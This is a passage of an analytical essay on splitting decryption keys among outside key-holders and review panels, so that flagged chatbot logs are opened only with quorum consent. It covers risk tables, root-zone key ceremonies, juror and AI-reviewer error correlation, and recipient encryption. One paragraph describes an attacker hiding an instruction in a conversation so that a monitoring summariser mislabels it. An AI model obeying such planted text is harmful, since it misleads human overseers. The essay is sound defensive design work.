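P(lockout) = Σ C(n, k) aᵏ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to t − 1

In a 3 of 5 quorum with p = 0.05 and a = 0.9, the chance that exactly three members are corrupt is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Adding the chances of four and five gives a total of 0.12%. The chance that exactly two are available is 10 × 0.9² × 0.1³, or 0.81%, and adding the chances of one and none gives a total of 0.86%.

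| Quorum | Wrongful opening | Lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 0.09% |

On these assumptions, IACR's switch from 3 of 3 to 2 of 3 cut the risk of a lockout to about a tenth of what it was but made collusion nearly 60 times as likely. The 3 of 5 quorum that a reader recommended makes both less likely than 2 of 3 does. With a quorum of just over half, both risks keep falling as the group grows.

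The two columns measure different harms. Most lockouts are temporary, because a key-holder who is on a plane today can answer tomorrow. Corrupt key-holders can open every log encrypted with their key, and nobody can undo that disclosure. A provider should therefore accept a higher risk of lockout than of wrongful opening, except perhaps in emergencies.

The lockout figures also assume that corrupt key-holders still answer proper requests. If they refuse, each key-holder has a 0.855 probability of being both honest and available, and the risk of lockout under a 3-of-5 quorum rises from 0.86% to 2.4%.

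A lost share is worse than a member's temporary absence because it affects every later request. After one loss, a 3 of 5 group needs three of the remaining four members, and the risk of a lockout is 5.2%. After two losses, it needs all three remaining members, like IACR's 3 of 3 group, and the risk is 27%. The group should replace a lost share immediately, while it still has members to spare.

Backups protect against loss too, but they can lower the quorum. Benaloh and colleagues describe three trustees around a table, each of whom gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. All three keys are still necessary, but any two people now hold them all. An organiser has a strong incentive to keep its own copy of every key, because if a volunteer loses a key and the system fails, the public will blame the organiser and probably not the volunteer. A chatbot provider would have the same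 incentive. Any rule about backups should state how few people could open a log if they used every copy they could reach.

### When one event compromises everyone

The table assumes that each key-holder is corrupted independently of the others. In practice, all of them might install the same faulty update, work for the same employer or live under the same government.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single event compromises all the key-holders at once. The total risk of a wrongful opening is then 0.01 + 0.99 × P, where P is the figure from the table. This is 1.11% for 3 of 5 and 1.00% for 5 of 9. Adding four key-holders divides the independent risk by about 35 but reduces the total by only a tenth. Keeping five and reducing the chance of the shared event to 0.1% would bring the total down to 0.22%. A provider should therefore spend money on making five key-holders independent before recruiting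 another four.

The elections that Benaloh and colleagues examined suggest that 1% may be optimistic. In the 2022 general election in Franklin County, Idaho, ordinary citizens served as trustees, using devices with pre-installed software. A trustee's fingerprint activated each device, but the election administrator controlled the safes that held the devices and backup copies of the keys on thumb drives. Although the election used a proper threshold scheme, the trustees provided little protection against the administrator.

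Swiss Post, whose system handles online voting in Swiss government elections, has done more to separate its keys. It holds four keys on machines with four different operating systems, so that a flaw in one does not expose them all. Several expert teams run the machines, but they all seem to answer to Swiss Post. The cantons, the Swiss regions that organise the elections, probably provide the more important protection, because they generate further keys themselves. That protection would be weaker if the cantons used software and hardware from Swiss Post.

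Splitting a key among machines that belong to one company has the same weakness. The cryptographer Matthew Green discussed it in *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging*, a post about a service that can divide a user's key among several servers. The protection from dividing the key depends on different parties running those servers.

Capping the number of key-holders who depend on the same supplier, employer or country can limit these shared risks. A supplier shared by t or more key-holders can open logs, and one shared by more than n − t can lock everyone out. In a 3-of-5 system, both limits set the cap at two key-holders. The group therefore needs at least three independent versions of the software, which is expensive, but threshold ElGamal is simple enough for separate teams to implement.

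Independent devices are of little use if their owners approve whatever they are shown. Benaloh and colleagues found that real trustees often press the buttons they are told to press, and would be unlikely to notice if a curious authority asked for extra decryptions. A key-holder's device should at least show which log it will help decrypt and whether that log matches a request the panel approved.

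### Requiring consent from different groups

A cap on the number of key-holders from each organisation cannot stop two organisations from opening a log together if they have enough key-holders between them. The group could instead require consent from several kinds of organisation. Cryptographers call the full list of key-holder combinations that can open a log the access structure.

Suppose the provider, a set of civil society groups and a security body each supply three key-holders, and opening a log requires two from each. The designers can build this rule by nested sharing, which means splitting the key and then splitting the pieces:

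1. They divide the secret key into three parts that add up to it, one for each group. The toy key, 7, could become 4, 9 and 5, which add up to 18, or 7 modulo 11. Two of the parts reveal nothing without the third.
2. Each group divides its part among its members with Shamir's method. The civil society groups could hide their 9 in the line 9 + 4z, which gives their members the shares 2, 6 and 10. Any two members can recover the 9.
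3. To open a log, two members of each group compute partial decryptions, which combine into one answer per group. In the earlier example, where the log's first number was 9, the groups' answers are 9⁴, 9⁹ and 9⁵, or 6, 2 and 8 modulo 23. They multiply to 96, or 4 modulo 23, which is the correct mask.

The groups don't need a dealer for this. The members of each group can jointly generate its key, and anyone can multiply the three public keys to get the one the server uses. Each group must also prove that it knows its secret key. Otherwise, the last group to publish could choose a public key that cancels out the other two and leaves it in sole control.

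If the rule requires only one person from each group, every member holds a copy of their group's share. This makes absences less of a problem, but a thief has to steal from only one person per group. The proofs that accompany partial decryptions also can't show which member of a group responded, because all members use the same share.

The table compares four rules for the same nine people, with the same 5% chance of corruption and 90% availability.

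| Rule | Wrongful opening | Lockout | Wrongful opening if two whole groups are corrupt | Lockout if one whole group refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 5 of the 9 | 0.003% | 0.09% | Certain | 11% |
| One from each group | 0.29% | 0.30% | 14% | Certain |
| Two from each group | 0.00004% | 8.2% | 0.7% | Certain |
| Two from each of any two groups | 0.02% | 0.23% | Certain | 5.5% |

If all the key-holders acted independently, the plain 5 of 9 rule would be difficult to improve on. But it gives no protection if two organisations turn corrupt, because together they control six of the nine key-holders. Requiring two key-holders from each organisation protects well against this, but it gives every organisation a veto, and about one proper request in twelve would fail at the first attempt even if all the organisations wanted to help.

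A group can also use its veto for reasons unrelated to the case. For example, civil society members might stop cooperating in protest at some other policy and block the investigation of a planned attack. A provider that worries more about this than about collusion between organisations could let any two groups open a conversation, but those two could then collude.

A charity that gets most of its income from the provider may be classed as civil society, but it adds little independence. The designers should check who funds and governs each organisation before they count it as a separate group.

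### The key ceremonies for the internet's root zone

The Domain Name System, the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, is a long-running precedent for outside key-holders. The operator of the root zone, the directory's top level, signs the zone cryptographically so that computers can detect forged entries. Anyone who stole the main signing key could undermine that protection across the internet.

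ICANN oversees the root zone through its affiliate PTI. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), hardware modules hold the zone's key in guarded facilities. Switching on a module takes three of seven Crypto Officers, who may not be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Enough officers must stay in the room while the module is active.

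The officers' credentials stay in the facility in safe deposit boxes, and the officers hold the keys. All the smartcards have the same published PIN, 11223344, so the module's security depends on physical control of the cards.

Seven other outsiders hold shares of a key that protects the backups, and recovering it takes five of them. Each must prove every year that they still have their share. The policy also requires procedures for permanently lost shares and for ceremonies that too few people can attend. If IACR's trustees had proved that they had their keys shortly before the vote, they might have caught a loss in time, though such a check cannot catch a later loss.

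The root zone's two thresholds are a good model for a chatbot quorum. Routine work needs a lower quorum, and restoring the key elsewhere, which is rarer and more dangerous, needs a higher one. A chatbot group could require three of five members to open one log and four of five to approve new classifier rules or software. The key-holders' hardware modules could enforce the higher threshold by checking for four signatures.

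The operator holds its ceremonies in public. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 57* (2025) records one in Culpeper, Virginia, on 24 April 2025, with a live broadcast, audit footage and the following day in reserve. LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, reported that four Crypto Officers attended, one more than the minimum. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* links to scripts, logs and photographs from the ceremonies and to independent audits. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an officer wrote that outside witnesses help build public trust in the system.

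The ceremonies have continued since 2010, but they are easier than opening chat logs. The operator knows months ahead what it will need to sign. The April 2025 ceremony, for example, covered the third quarter of the year. If a future ceremony is in doubt, the policy lets the operator prepare extra signatures and lock them away. Key-holders for a chatbot cannot approve next month's openings in advance, because nobody knows which conversations will be flagged. They also need to act faster. The root zone operator must be able to arrange a ceremony at 30 days' notice, but a provider that keeps logs for only 30 days would have deleted the log by then.

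Another difference is that each hardware module contains the whole signing key. The officers switch the module on but don't hold shares of the key, and they rely on watching what the operator does with it. In 2008 the US government considered a design, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, that would have divided the key among several organisations, an arrangement much closer to a chatbot quorum.

The root zone's choice of three out of seven also favours availability. With the probabilities used above, the risk of a lockout would be 0.02%, but the risk of enough corrupt officers to form a quorum would be 0.38%, three times the figure for 3 of 5. This is reasonable for a signing key, because many people watch it being used and the operator can replace it if it is stolen. A group of seven overseeing chatbot logs should probably require four, because a leaked conversation can't be made private again.

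### Appointing, paying and removing key-holders

The root zone operator finds its outsiders by inviting statements of interest from the internet community. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 Crypto Officers, seven for each of two facilities, as well as seven holders of recovery shares and 12 backups. The 21 active members come from 17 countries. Four have served since 2010, and 11 of the 14 Crypto Officers started in 2022 or later, so the group has replaced many of its members without starting over.

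A chatbot provider could copy the ban on affiliated members, the public list of names and the trained backups. It shouldn't choose all the members itself, even from a pool of outsiders, because it could keep choosing people who rarely refuse. The cap on shared suppliers can also apply to appointments, so in a 3 of 5 system no single body should appoint more than two members. For example, a privacy regulator, a bar association, a university, a security organisation and a consumer group might each appoint one.

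Expertise is harder to arrange. Benaloh and colleagues note that members of the public usually lack the tools and knowledge to act independently, while a group made up only of experts may look to the public like an elite. Appointing institutions instead of individuals would help, since a university can have a lawyer and a security engineer work on the same request. An institution also keeps its share when an employee leaves, provided several staff can use it. But the institution then needs internal rules to stop any one of them from using the share alone.

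The workload will probably force the provider to pay the key-holders. Root zone officers attend a few scheduled ceremonies, but requests to open chatbot logs could arrive all day. If a service handled a million conversations a day and requested every one of the roughly 1,090 flagged logs in the earlier example, with three partial decryptions per log, each of five key-holders would average about 650 a day. No volunteer could check that many properly. The provider would have to request far fewer logs, or the key-holders would need full-time staff.

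Payment also creates a shared dependency, because a provider that pays all five key-holders has some influence over all of them. The provider could reduce this influence by paying several years' fees into an independent fund at the start. The fee should not depend on how many requests a key-holder approves. Terms should be fixed and non-renewable, so that nobody has to please the provider to keep the job, and staggering them would prevent all the key-holders from leaving at once.

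Removing key-holders needs similar protection. Benaloh and colleagues describe systems in which the other members can cancel a lost or unreliable member's share by refreshing their own shares without it, which shrinks the group by one but leaves the quorum the same. They warn that an administrator might falsely declare a working device broken to exclude it. If a chatbot provider could exclude key-holders this way, it could remove the two strictest members of a 3 of 5 group and press for more lenient replacements. The rules should therefore list the grounds for removal, such as a lost share, repeated absence or a conflict of interest. The other key-holders should decide whether one of these applies, and the body that appointed the member should name the replacement.

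The choice of key-holders and quorum size offers no protection if the provider can stop using the group's key. It could generate a new key pair, keep the private key and encrypt all future logs with its own public key without the key-holders noticing. Benaloh and colleagues make the same point about elections, where trustees have to check that the key in use is the one they generated. For a chatbot, the enclave's measurement could cover the group's published public key, so that users' apps would detect a replacement.

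### Whether the provider should hold a share

Giving the provider one of the five shares weakens the protection, because the provider also stores the encrypted logs and is therefore the party that most needs restraining. A dishonest provider with a share would need only two corrupt members among the other four to open a conversation. If each member independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the probability that at least two are is 1.4%. If the provider held no share, it would need three of five outsiders, and the probability would fall to 0.12%.

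Giving the provider a veto is less dangerous. The designers could do this with nested sharing, which would split the secret into one part for the provider and another shared among five outside key-holders. Opening a log would then require the provider and any three of the outsiders. The provider could not use its part in place of an outsider's, and outsiders who stole a copy of the encrypted logs could not read them without the provider. Similarly, decrypting votes in Swiss elections requires keys from both Swiss Post and the canton.

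The provider already has most of a veto without any key, because it can decline to request an opening or refuse to hand over the log. A cryptographic veto would add protection mainly if the log were stolen. But if the provider lost its part of the key and had no backup, every log would become unreadable.

The provider could also abuse a veto to protect itself. If a flagged conversation shows that the provider's chatbot gave someone detailed help with an attack, investigators might want to read it, while the provider would prefer that nobody did. To handle such cases, a group would have to deny the provider a cryptographic veto and keep copies of flagged logs with an independent custodian. The custodian could not read them without the quorum, but colluding key-holders would have a second place to obtain them.

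On balance, the provider should hold no share that counts towards the quorum. Giving it a separate part of the key that is always required for decryption makes sense if the main fear is collusion among outsiders or theft of the stored logs. If the overseers are also supposed to investigate the provider's failures, the provider should hold no part of the key.

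## How a panel decides whether to open a conversation

When a provider asks to open a flagged log, the panel's members could read the conversation before voting, but then several strangers would already have seen what the vote was meant to protect. If they vote without reading it, they have little more information than the classifier had and may approve whatever it flags. In the earlier example of a million conversations, approving every flagged log would open about 1,000 harmless conversations along with the 90 harmful ones.

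### Showing the panel a little at a time

A compromise is to reveal the conversation in stages and let the panel stop at any of them.

| Stage | What the panel sees | What this reveals about the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category and severity | "Cyber, severity 3" | That software suspects them of this kind of misuse | Gives members no reason to disagree with the classifier |
| Automated summary | A few sentences about the request and its apparent purpose | The subject, and often an illness, a job or a relationship | May leave out or invent something important |
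| Redacted extract | Some passages, with names removed | Their own words, which an acquaintance might recognise | Takes passages out of context |
| Full text | Everything | Everything, including unrelated matters | Leaves nothing to protect |

The panel doesn't need to know whose conversation it is judging, so the request should leave out the account.

The software has to prepare the summary and the extract during the scan, while it can still read the text. It then encrypts each stage with its own random key, so partial decryptions for the summary can't be used to open the full text. The stages can have different quorums if the key-holders generate a separate group key for each. For example, two of five key-holders might be enough to release a summary, but not the conversation.

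*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic followed a similar order when monitoring an early version of Claude that could operate a computer. A language model summarised each exchange in a few hundred tokens, then combined one user's summaries into an overall report. A reviewer read the report first. If it suggested a violation, the reviewer read the exchanges it cited and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the cited exchanges are the ones most likely to support the report's conclusion. For the same reason, an extract for a panel should mix flagged passages with random ones.

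Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original conversations and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding whether there was harm. The summaries came from a 2024 model, and newer models probably do better. But at a 4% failure rate, about 44 of 1,090 flags would have inadequate summaries, and a panel that sees only the summaries couldn't tell which ones.

Some errors would be deliberate. An attacker might hide an instruction in the conversation for the summariser to describe it as chemistry homework. Sumers and colleagues kept their exact prompt secret to make such attacks harder. A provider could also tell the summariser to stress whatever looks suspicious, so the key-holders should approve the summariser's instructions along with the classifier's rules.

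Anthropic puts the same access controls on summaries as on the original text, which makes sense because a sentence about someone's HIV medication is sensitive whether the user or a model wrote it. With a five-member panel, five people would read a summary of each of the 1,000 harmless conversations, whereas today one reviewer might read each conversation in full. The panel is a clear improvement only if the summaries are short and anonymous.

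### What five votes can achieve

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed why a group of fallible people can judge better than one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version of his theorem. Suppose the members of a group choose between two answers, each member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and their errors are independent. As the group grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty. If each member is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time in a group of three, 94% in a group of five and 98% in a group of nine. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 32% of the time, and larger groups do worse.

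Panel members may be better at recognising harmless conversations than harmful ones. Suppose each member approves 80% of requests based on true flags and 10% of those based on false flags. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the formula used earlier for corrupt key-holders gives a true flag a 94.2% chance of enough approvals, so the panel opens about 85 of the 90 harmful conversations. A false flag has a 0.86% chance, so the panel opens about nine of the 1,000 harmless ones.

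| Rule | Harmful conversations opened | Harmless conversations opened | Share of openings that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| 2 of 5 | 89 | 81 | 52% |
| 3 of 5 | 85 | 9 | 91% |
| 4 of 5 | 66 | 0.5 | 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 29 | 0.01 | Almost 100% |

Raising the quorum from 3 of 5 to 4 of 5 means the panel opens about eight fewer harmless conversations but misses about 18 more harmful ones. On these figures, a provider should choose the stricter rule only if it thinks opening a harmless conversation is more than twice as bad as missing a harmful one. That might be true for spam but not for biological weapons, so the rule could vary by category.

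The assumptions about panel members seem plausible. Two of the assumed members would disagree on about 19% of flags, and *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two audits in which Reddit moderators disagreed on 13% and 23% of comments. The comparison is limited because those moderators could read the comments, and because two people who agree may both be wrong.

Research on criminal trials is less encouraging. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, compared juries' verdicts with those the judges had privately recorded in the same cases. Judge and jury agreed in 77% of 290 recent American trials, when chance alone would have produced 62%. Spencer estimated that the juries were right in at most 87% of cases. Using a more detailed model, Spencer also estimated that they convicted about a quarter of the defendants who were not guilty, though the margin of error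 was wide. A panel that erred this often would open 250 harmless conversations, not nine. Prosecutors usually drop weak cases before trial, so the innocent defendants who remain are probably harder to recognise than most false flags. But a jury hears both sides, while a panel might have only three sentences of text to judge from.

### When members make the same mistakes

The figure of nine wrongful openings also assumes that panel members make errors independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that secret voting is not enough to ensure this, because people who have seen the same evidence tend to be wrong about the same cases.

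Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that shared evidence limits how accurate a group can be. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If a summary makes an innocent person look guilty, even a thousand careful readers will probably reach the wrong conclusion.

Suppose 4% of the harmless conversations have summaries that look as bad as a real attack's, and each member approves 80% of these. Members approve only 7% of the rest, which keeps their average at 10%. The 3-of-5 rule then opens about 41 harmless conversations instead of nine. The 4-of-5 rule opens about 30 instead of fewer than one, so a stricter vote does little to guard against misleading summaries.

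Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors. In this example, ρ is about 0.23 for the harmless conversations, so the five members are equivalent to about 2.6 independent members.

Evidence from working reviewers is harder to interpret. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) compared one trained reviewer at Pinterest with a majority of three, using experts' answers as the standard. In two policy areas, the majority caught about three percentage points more of the violations, and its rate of wrongly flagging harmless posts was one to two points lower. For the panel members assumed above, three independent votes would raise detection by almost ten points. The smaller gain at Pinterest could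 mean that its reviewers made the same mistakes, or that they were already too accurate to improve much. Pinterest keeps the absolute figures confidential.

The classifier can also make members' votes less reliable. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) models groups in which some voters follow an "opinion leader", and converts that influence into a correlation between votes. Panel members could follow the classifier in the same way, and because it has flagged every case they see, following it would mean voting to open. If each member independently does this in one case out of five and otherwise judges as before, the 3-of-5 rule opens 138 harmless conversations. To detect this, the provider could mix in invented cases with known answers. A member who voted to open most of the harmless ones would need retraining or replacing.

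Panel members influence each other too. In *Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations*, Burghardt, Rand and Girvan (2017) used the votes and deliberation times of American juries to test models of how jurors decide. Models in which jurors decided independently mostly fitted the data poorly. In the best model, jurors tended to adopt the majority's opinion but became harder to persuade the longer they had held their own. The majority's influence was stronger in juries of six than in juries of twelve, which suggests it would also be strong in a panel of five.

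Banning discussion, however, could make a panel's decisions less consistent. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) brought the same online juries back under new pseudonyms to judge similar cases. Juries that deliberated were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened the initial majority's view. Combining people's opinions without discussion made decisions less consistent. The best procedure is probably to hold a private first vote on every case, then discuss the close ones. Venire also hides other moderators' votes from each moderator until they have voted.

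### When a vote is also a partial decryption

Moderators in Cerberus, the messaging system by Pattison and Hopper, vote by sending partial decryptions. *Threshold Moderation for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Christman and Eskandarian, 2023) similarly splits a key among moderators so that a majority must consent before anyone can prove who sent a message. It leaves the problem of actively malicious moderators for future work.

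Combining votes and keys is simple, and honest key-holders cannot open a log that too few of them approve. But the threshold t then determines both how many people must collude and how strictly the panel judges, so the provider can't change one without changing the other. Under the assumptions in the previous section, moving from 3 of 5 to 4 of 5 reduces the risk of a corrupt quorum from 0.12% to 0.003%, but it also reduces the number of harmful conversations opened from 85 to 66.

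An absence also counts as a vote against opening. If each member is available 90% of the time, each approves opening a harmful conversation only 72% of the time. The panel then opens 78 harmful conversations under the 3-of-5 rule and 51 under the 4-of-5 rule.

### A separate panel that signs its verdict

The provider could instead let one group judge and another hold the keys:

1. Software draws five people at random from a pool of trained reviewers, using public random numbers that neither the provider nor the key-holders can control.
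2. The five examine the case in stages and vote.
3. Members who approve sign a verdict that contains the log's fingerprint, the stage they want opened and an expiry date.
4. Each key-holder's hardware module checks that the signers were on the panel for this case and that there are enough of them. It also checks the flag's certificate, then computes a partial decryption.

The designers can now choose the two thresholds separately. They might use a 3-of-5 vote among reviewers to catch most misuse and a 5-of-9 quorum of key-holders to prevent collusion. The system can have many reviewers who are easy to replace, while the key-holders remain a small, stable group that doesn't have to read hundreds of requests a day.

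This arrangement requires trust in whoever runs the pool. Suppose 20 of 200 reviewers secretly work for the provider. The chance that a random panel of five includes at least three of them is about 0.8%. But if the provider could resubmit a refused request to 100 new panels, it would have a better than even chance of getting at least one panel with a corrupt majority. The modules should therefore reject a repeated request for the same log unless the original panel agrees that there is new evidence.

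Colluding key-holders can ignore the verdict, just as they can ignore a label, unless their modules enforce the check. But if the modules respond automatically to every valid verdict, the key-holders provide no second opinion. They should at least examine a random sample of verdicts.

Gregoire and colleagues, whose encrypted messaging system lets users choose among approved moderators, showed that separating the moderator from the platform necessarily increases the platform's server costs. For a chatbot, paying the reviewers would be the larger expense.

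The panel's membership also affects whether users accept its decisions. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan et al. (2022) showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. These decision-makers included a jury of six randomly selected, trained users and a panel of six experts, both described as reaching a unanimous decision after a video discussion. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than juries or algorithms, but agreeing with the decision mattered more than who had made it.

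### Thirty-four working days per million conversations

If five people each spend three minutes on every one of 1,090 flags, they need about 272 hours in total, or 34 eight-hour days, per million conversations. A service with a million conversations a day would need at least 34 full-time reviewers, and more to cover weekends and holidays. Three minutes is enough to read a summary but not a long conversation.

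The easiest way to save time is to stop consulting members once the result is certain. The software could ask three members first, and the others only if those three disagree. This gives the same decisions in about 182 hours.

Other ways to reduce the panel's work change the result. One member could screen every flag, and the other four would vote only on those the screener approves. Opening a log would still take three approvals, so no one could do it alone, but the screener alone could dismiss a real attack. An AI reviewer could do the screening instead. In the table, the AI is assumed to pass 95% of true flags and 30% of false ones to the full panel, and to make its errors independently of people.

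| Method | Hours of human work | Harmful conversations opened | Harmless conversations opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five members judge every flag | 272 | 85 | 9 |
| Stop when the result is certain | 182 | 85 | 9 |
| One member screens first | 89 | 70 | 5 |
| AI reviewer screens first | 96 | 81 | 3 |

Triage software such as Venire can also predict which comments a team of moderators will disagree about and recommend only those for a panel. In a simulation on a large collection of toxic comments, Koshy and colleagues came close to the consistency of full panel review while sending a third of the cases to a panel. On a smaller dataset based on a real Reddit rule, they needed a panel for 60%. A chatbot provider could use such software to close obvious false alarms quickly, but it should still require a quorum to open a conversation, even when the software predicts that reviewers would agree.

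Reviewing only a random sample of flags is better for measuring errors than for catching attackers. A 10% sample would contain nine of the 90 true flags and leave the other 81 unexamined. Sampling can still be a useful check on the AI reviewer in the table, which would dismiss about 700 flags, including four or five true ones. At a million conversations a day, a 10% sample of those dismissals would contain a true flag only about every other day, so measuring how much the AI misses would take months.

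### AI reviewers

AI reviewers are already cheap enough to examine every flag. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that language models cut the cost of labelling by about 95%. They also compared a majority of three model judgements with a single trained reviewer. In one policy area, the AI majority's detection rate for violations was five percentage points lower than the human's, but its rate of wrongly flagging harmless posts was also 2.7 points lower. In the other area, both rates were within a point of the human's. Individual models varied much more, with detection rates in the first area ranging from 14 points below the human's to four points above, so a provider would have to test its AI reviewer on the kinds of cases it expects to handle.

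Models also agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, at least on simple questions. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Their judgements of rudeness matched those of Bluesky's moderation service on 84% to 91% of posts, while human moderators agreed with each other on 83% to 92%. Rudeness is usually visible in a single post, but whether a request for malware is innocent or criminal may depend on who is asking.

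An AI reviewer is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the classifier, but there is good reason to doubt that it will. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company's classifiers are Claude models with special prompts or extra training, so a Claude reviewer could share their mistakes. Human reviewers can too. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling content, explains that platforms give frontline reviewers rigid rules, then train models to predict the reviewers' decisions. A bad rule can therefore cause the same mistakes in both.

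Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much AI models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent voters, and five of them were equivalent to about two. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be equivalent to between four and six independent voters on these tasks, so people also shared mistakes, but less often.

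Using a reviewer from another developer may help only a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated labelling for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between AI judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. In Kohli's study, the difference between same-family and cross-family pairs was much smaller, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers. Kohli tested older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors may still be correlated.

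The AI row in the table therefore gives an optimistic figure for how many harmless conversations the panel would open. If the same false flags fool both the AI and people, the panel will still open about nine harmless conversations, and the screening will have saved only time.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a system in which AI decides easy cases and gives human experts reasons to consider in hard ones. On a chatbot panel, AI should decide a case alone only when the flag is easy to dismiss. In hard cases, members should vote before they see the AI's reasons, since a persuasive explanation could make the AI another opinion leader. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and an understanding of a community's values, and that AI can only draw on the past. AI reviewers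 can probably do more of this than the paper suggests, but a user whose conversation might be opened would still have good reason to want people to make the final decision.

### Specialist knowledge and distressing material

A panel of generalists may be unable to tell a routine virology question from a step towards a weapon, or a security tester from an attacker. Anthropic planned to use its summaries to help subject experts review possible cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. A quorum system would need similar experts on call.

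One expert on a panel of five can easily end up deciding alone, because the other four have no basis for disagreeing. It would be better to have two experts write separate opinions on narrow questions, such as whether the requested steps would work and whether they have a common legitimate use. The panel would then decide whether the danger justified opening the conversation. This division would also keep dangerous details from members who don't need them. If the experts disagree, the panel should see both opinions.

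Reading flagged conversations can also harm the reviewers, some of whom will read descriptions of abuse, torture or suicide every day. A panel makes this worse by replacing one reader with five. Staged disclosure helps because members can reject most false alarms after reading a short summary. Pinterest uses models for most of the labelling and reserves human review for trained professionals with wellness safeguards. A chatbot provider should also limit daily hours, rotate people between categories and let members decline a case without giving a reason. The pool must then be large enough to replace members who decline quickly, especially when a threat is urgent.

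### Reasons and appeals

A partial decryption shows that a key-holder agreed to open a conversation, but not why. The panel should therefore write a short reason for every opening, naming the rule involved, the evidence and why a less revealing stage was not enough. Writing reasons for the 94 openings under the 3-of-5 rule, at five minutes each, would add about eight hours of work per million conversations. Software could check for vague or missing reasons, as some academic peer-review systems already do. Because a reason may reveal part of the conversation, the provider should encrypt it and publish only aggregate figures, such as the share of requests that the panel refused in each category.

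A user who loses an account after an opening needs a way to challenge the ban. Different people should hear the appeal, and they should read the relevant conversation in full. If they saw only the original summary, they would probably repeat the original mistake. The user can send a copy from their own chat history. If the server stored a fingerprint of the conversation when it encrypted the log, the appeal panel can confirm that the user has not edited the copy, and the key-holders don't need to decrypt the log again.

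A successful appeal can restore the account and require the provider to delete the released text, but it can't make the reviewers forget what they read. The provider should also add the case to the tests for its classifier, summariser and panel members, because other users may trigger the same mistake.

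## Who receives the decrypted text and how secret decryption is detected

Once a panel approves opening a conversation, at least three key-holders compute partial decryptions, and whoever combines them can read the conversation. In the toy example, anyone who collected the partial decryptions 12, 18 and 9 could calculate the mask, 4, and unlock the log. If the key-holders send their partial decryptions to the provider's server, everyone with access to that server can get the text, even if the panel meant it for one investigator.

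### Sending the text to one recipient

The key-holders can encrypt their partial decryptions with the recipient's public key. Suppose the recipient's secret key in the toy example is 3, so the public key is 2³ = 8. Key-holder 1, whose partial decryption is 12, picks the random number 2 and sends 2² = 4 and 12 × 8², which is 9 modulo 23. An eavesdropper sees only 4 and 9. The recipient calculates 4³, which is 18 modulo 23, and divides 9 by 18, also modulo 23, to get 12.

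The panel should name the recipient's public key in its verdict, and each key-holder's hardware module should reject any other key. Otherwise, an insider could substitute their own key and receive the text. The key-holders also have to adapt their proofs of correct decryption to cover the encrypted answers.

The recipient can be an enclave instead of a person. The enclave combines the key-holders' answers, shows the text to the named investigator and deletes everything when the case closes. If a request fails after two key-holders have answered, the enclave can delete those answers too, whereas a person could keep them and wait for a third. The enclave could also add a hidden mark to each reader's copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its reader.

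Cryptography cannot stop the investigator from photographing the screen or retyping the conversation without the mark. The provider has to rely on ordinary precautions, such as allowing few readers and punishing leaks.

### Collusion that leaves no trace

When three key-holders collude to open a log on a private computer, nothing changes on the provider's servers or in the log itself.

Green and colleagues contrast this with the theft of a signing key. A thief who signs something with a stolen key produces a forged certificate or signed malware that others may find, whereas decrypting a message produces only a readable copy, which can stay secret forever.

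An auditor could plant decoys, such as an invented user's conversation containing the password to a fake bank account. If someone tries the password, the auditor knows the conversation has leaked. This might catch thieves who search many logs for money, but not three key-holders who open one real conversation as a favour to a friend.

### Tracing a decoder back to its makers

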